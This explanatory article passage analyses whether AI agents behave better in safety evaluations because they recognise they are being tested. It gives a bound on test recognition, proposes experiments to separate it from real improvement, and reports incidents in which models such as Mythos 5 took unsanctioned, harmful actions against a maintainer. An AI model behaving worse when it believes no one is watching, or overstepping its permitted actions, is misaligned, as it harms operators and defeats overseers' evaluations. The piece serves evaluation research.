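A model may behave better if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, but worse if it thinks its victims are imaginary. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the replies to its commands were fabricated. Its 32% rate may therefore overstate how often it would harm real people, while the newer Anthropic models' rates may understate how often they would.

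Anthropic and the institute agree that the newer models did better, but interpret this differently. XenoSpectrum (2026), a technology news site, reports that Anthropic suggested in its October assessment that better training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its explanation, but its September work provides some evidence for it. Adding more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning in an evaluation that the training had not included. However, a model might have recognised that evaluation as a test too.

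### How much could recognition explain?

A simple calculation limits how much of the improvement could be specific to tests. Let s be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, h₁ its rate of harmful conduct in those runs, and h₂ its rate in the others. Then

measured rate = s × h₁ + (1 − s) × h₂

The best a model can do when it recognises a test is never to cause harm, so h₁ is at least zero. This gives an upper limit for h₂:

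h₂ ≤ measured rate / (1 − s)

For a measured rate of 1%, like that of Opus 5, the limits are:

| Share of tests recognised, s | Highest possible harmful rate when the model does not recognise the test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |

If the model recognised half the tests, its rate on the other half would be 2%, far below Mythos 5's 60%, so its conduct must have improved greatly. Recognition could explain the whole improvement only if the model recognised more than 98% of tests. If it recognised 90%, both could have contributed, as better conduct might have cut the rate from 60% to 10% and recognition might have cut it from 10% to 1%.

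This limit is only as accurate as the estimate of s, and Mythos 5's figures of 2% and 45% show how much that estimate depends on the method. The unrecognised scenarios may also differ from the others, for instance by being less tempting.

An agent may also recognise a test because it is cautious. If it stops to ask whether its plan could hurt a stranger, it may go on to ask why anyone would give it such a strange task. A more careful agent would then mention tests more often. If it has the same suspicion during real work, it will be careful there too. The greatest risk to an operator is an agent that recognises tests reliably and behaves worse when it is sure it isn't in one.

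### Experiments that could separate them

The most direct experiment would keep the temptation the same and make the test harder to recognise. Testers could start from records of real work, remove artificial details, and ask a separate copy of the model whether each version looks like a test. If recognition fell from 90% to 10% while the harmful rate stayed near 1%, the model's behaviour would have improved. If the harmful rate climbed towards 60%, the improvement would be mostly limited to recognisable tests. Distinguishing a harmful rate of 1% from 5% would take about 280 runs of each version, preferably in different scenarios.

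Testers could also keep the scenario the same and change what the model believes about it. They could replay it once with a summary that mentions that someone will review the agent's conduct, and once with that detail left out. Anthropic tried something similar when it questioned Mythos 5 after one of its other incidents. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Because a model may not believe what it is told, testers would need to check whether the edit had changed its expectations.

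A developer can go further because it can change the model itself. It could train two copies that differ only in whether they received the additional training on good conduct, then measure how much harm each causes and how often each recognizes the test. If the additional training reduced harm but left recognition unchanged, recognition probably wouldn't explain the difference. The developer could also look for the internal activity that accompanies suspicion of a test, suppress that activity, and rerun the scenarios. If harm increased, the model had probably been holding back because it suspected a test, but the developer would have to check that it hadn't suppressed caution in general.

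Testers can avoid much of this problem by having an operational agent investigate live incidents while the software holds each command until an engineer approves it. The alerts and logs would be real, so the delay would be almost the only sign of a test. This would measure how often the agent proposes harmful commands in common incidents, but testers would still have to stage rare ones.

### The rate in one situation

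Like staging a lost database, a replay estimates p, the probability of harmful conduct in the restored situation, but not r, how often such situations arise. The institute chose this situation because something had already gone wrong in it, and it started the replay after the agent had acted against the maintainer. From that point, with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued in every run. Anthropic reports that in 43 runs from the beginning of the exercise, the model took unsanctioned actions of any kind in nine (21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%). That rate applies only to an exercise with internet access, missing safeguards and faulty tasks.

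Small changes in the situation can matter as much as changes in the model. Anthropic built its own simulation of one of its September cases, in which the agent could not complete its task within its limits. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In the institute's 100 scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attempted the most serious step in 1% of runs or fewer. Anthropic and the institute defined harm differently, but an operator who had seen only one of these results would judge the two models very differently from an operator who had seen only the other.

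Estimating how common such incidents are requires searching ordinary records. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found four incidents of this severity involving seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. But fewer than 2% of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access, so most of the agents had no opportunity to cause such an incident.

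The institute no longer gives agents internet access by default in its hacking tests, which should make this type of incident much rarer there. But Mythos 5 would probably still continue nearly every time if it started from the same summary.
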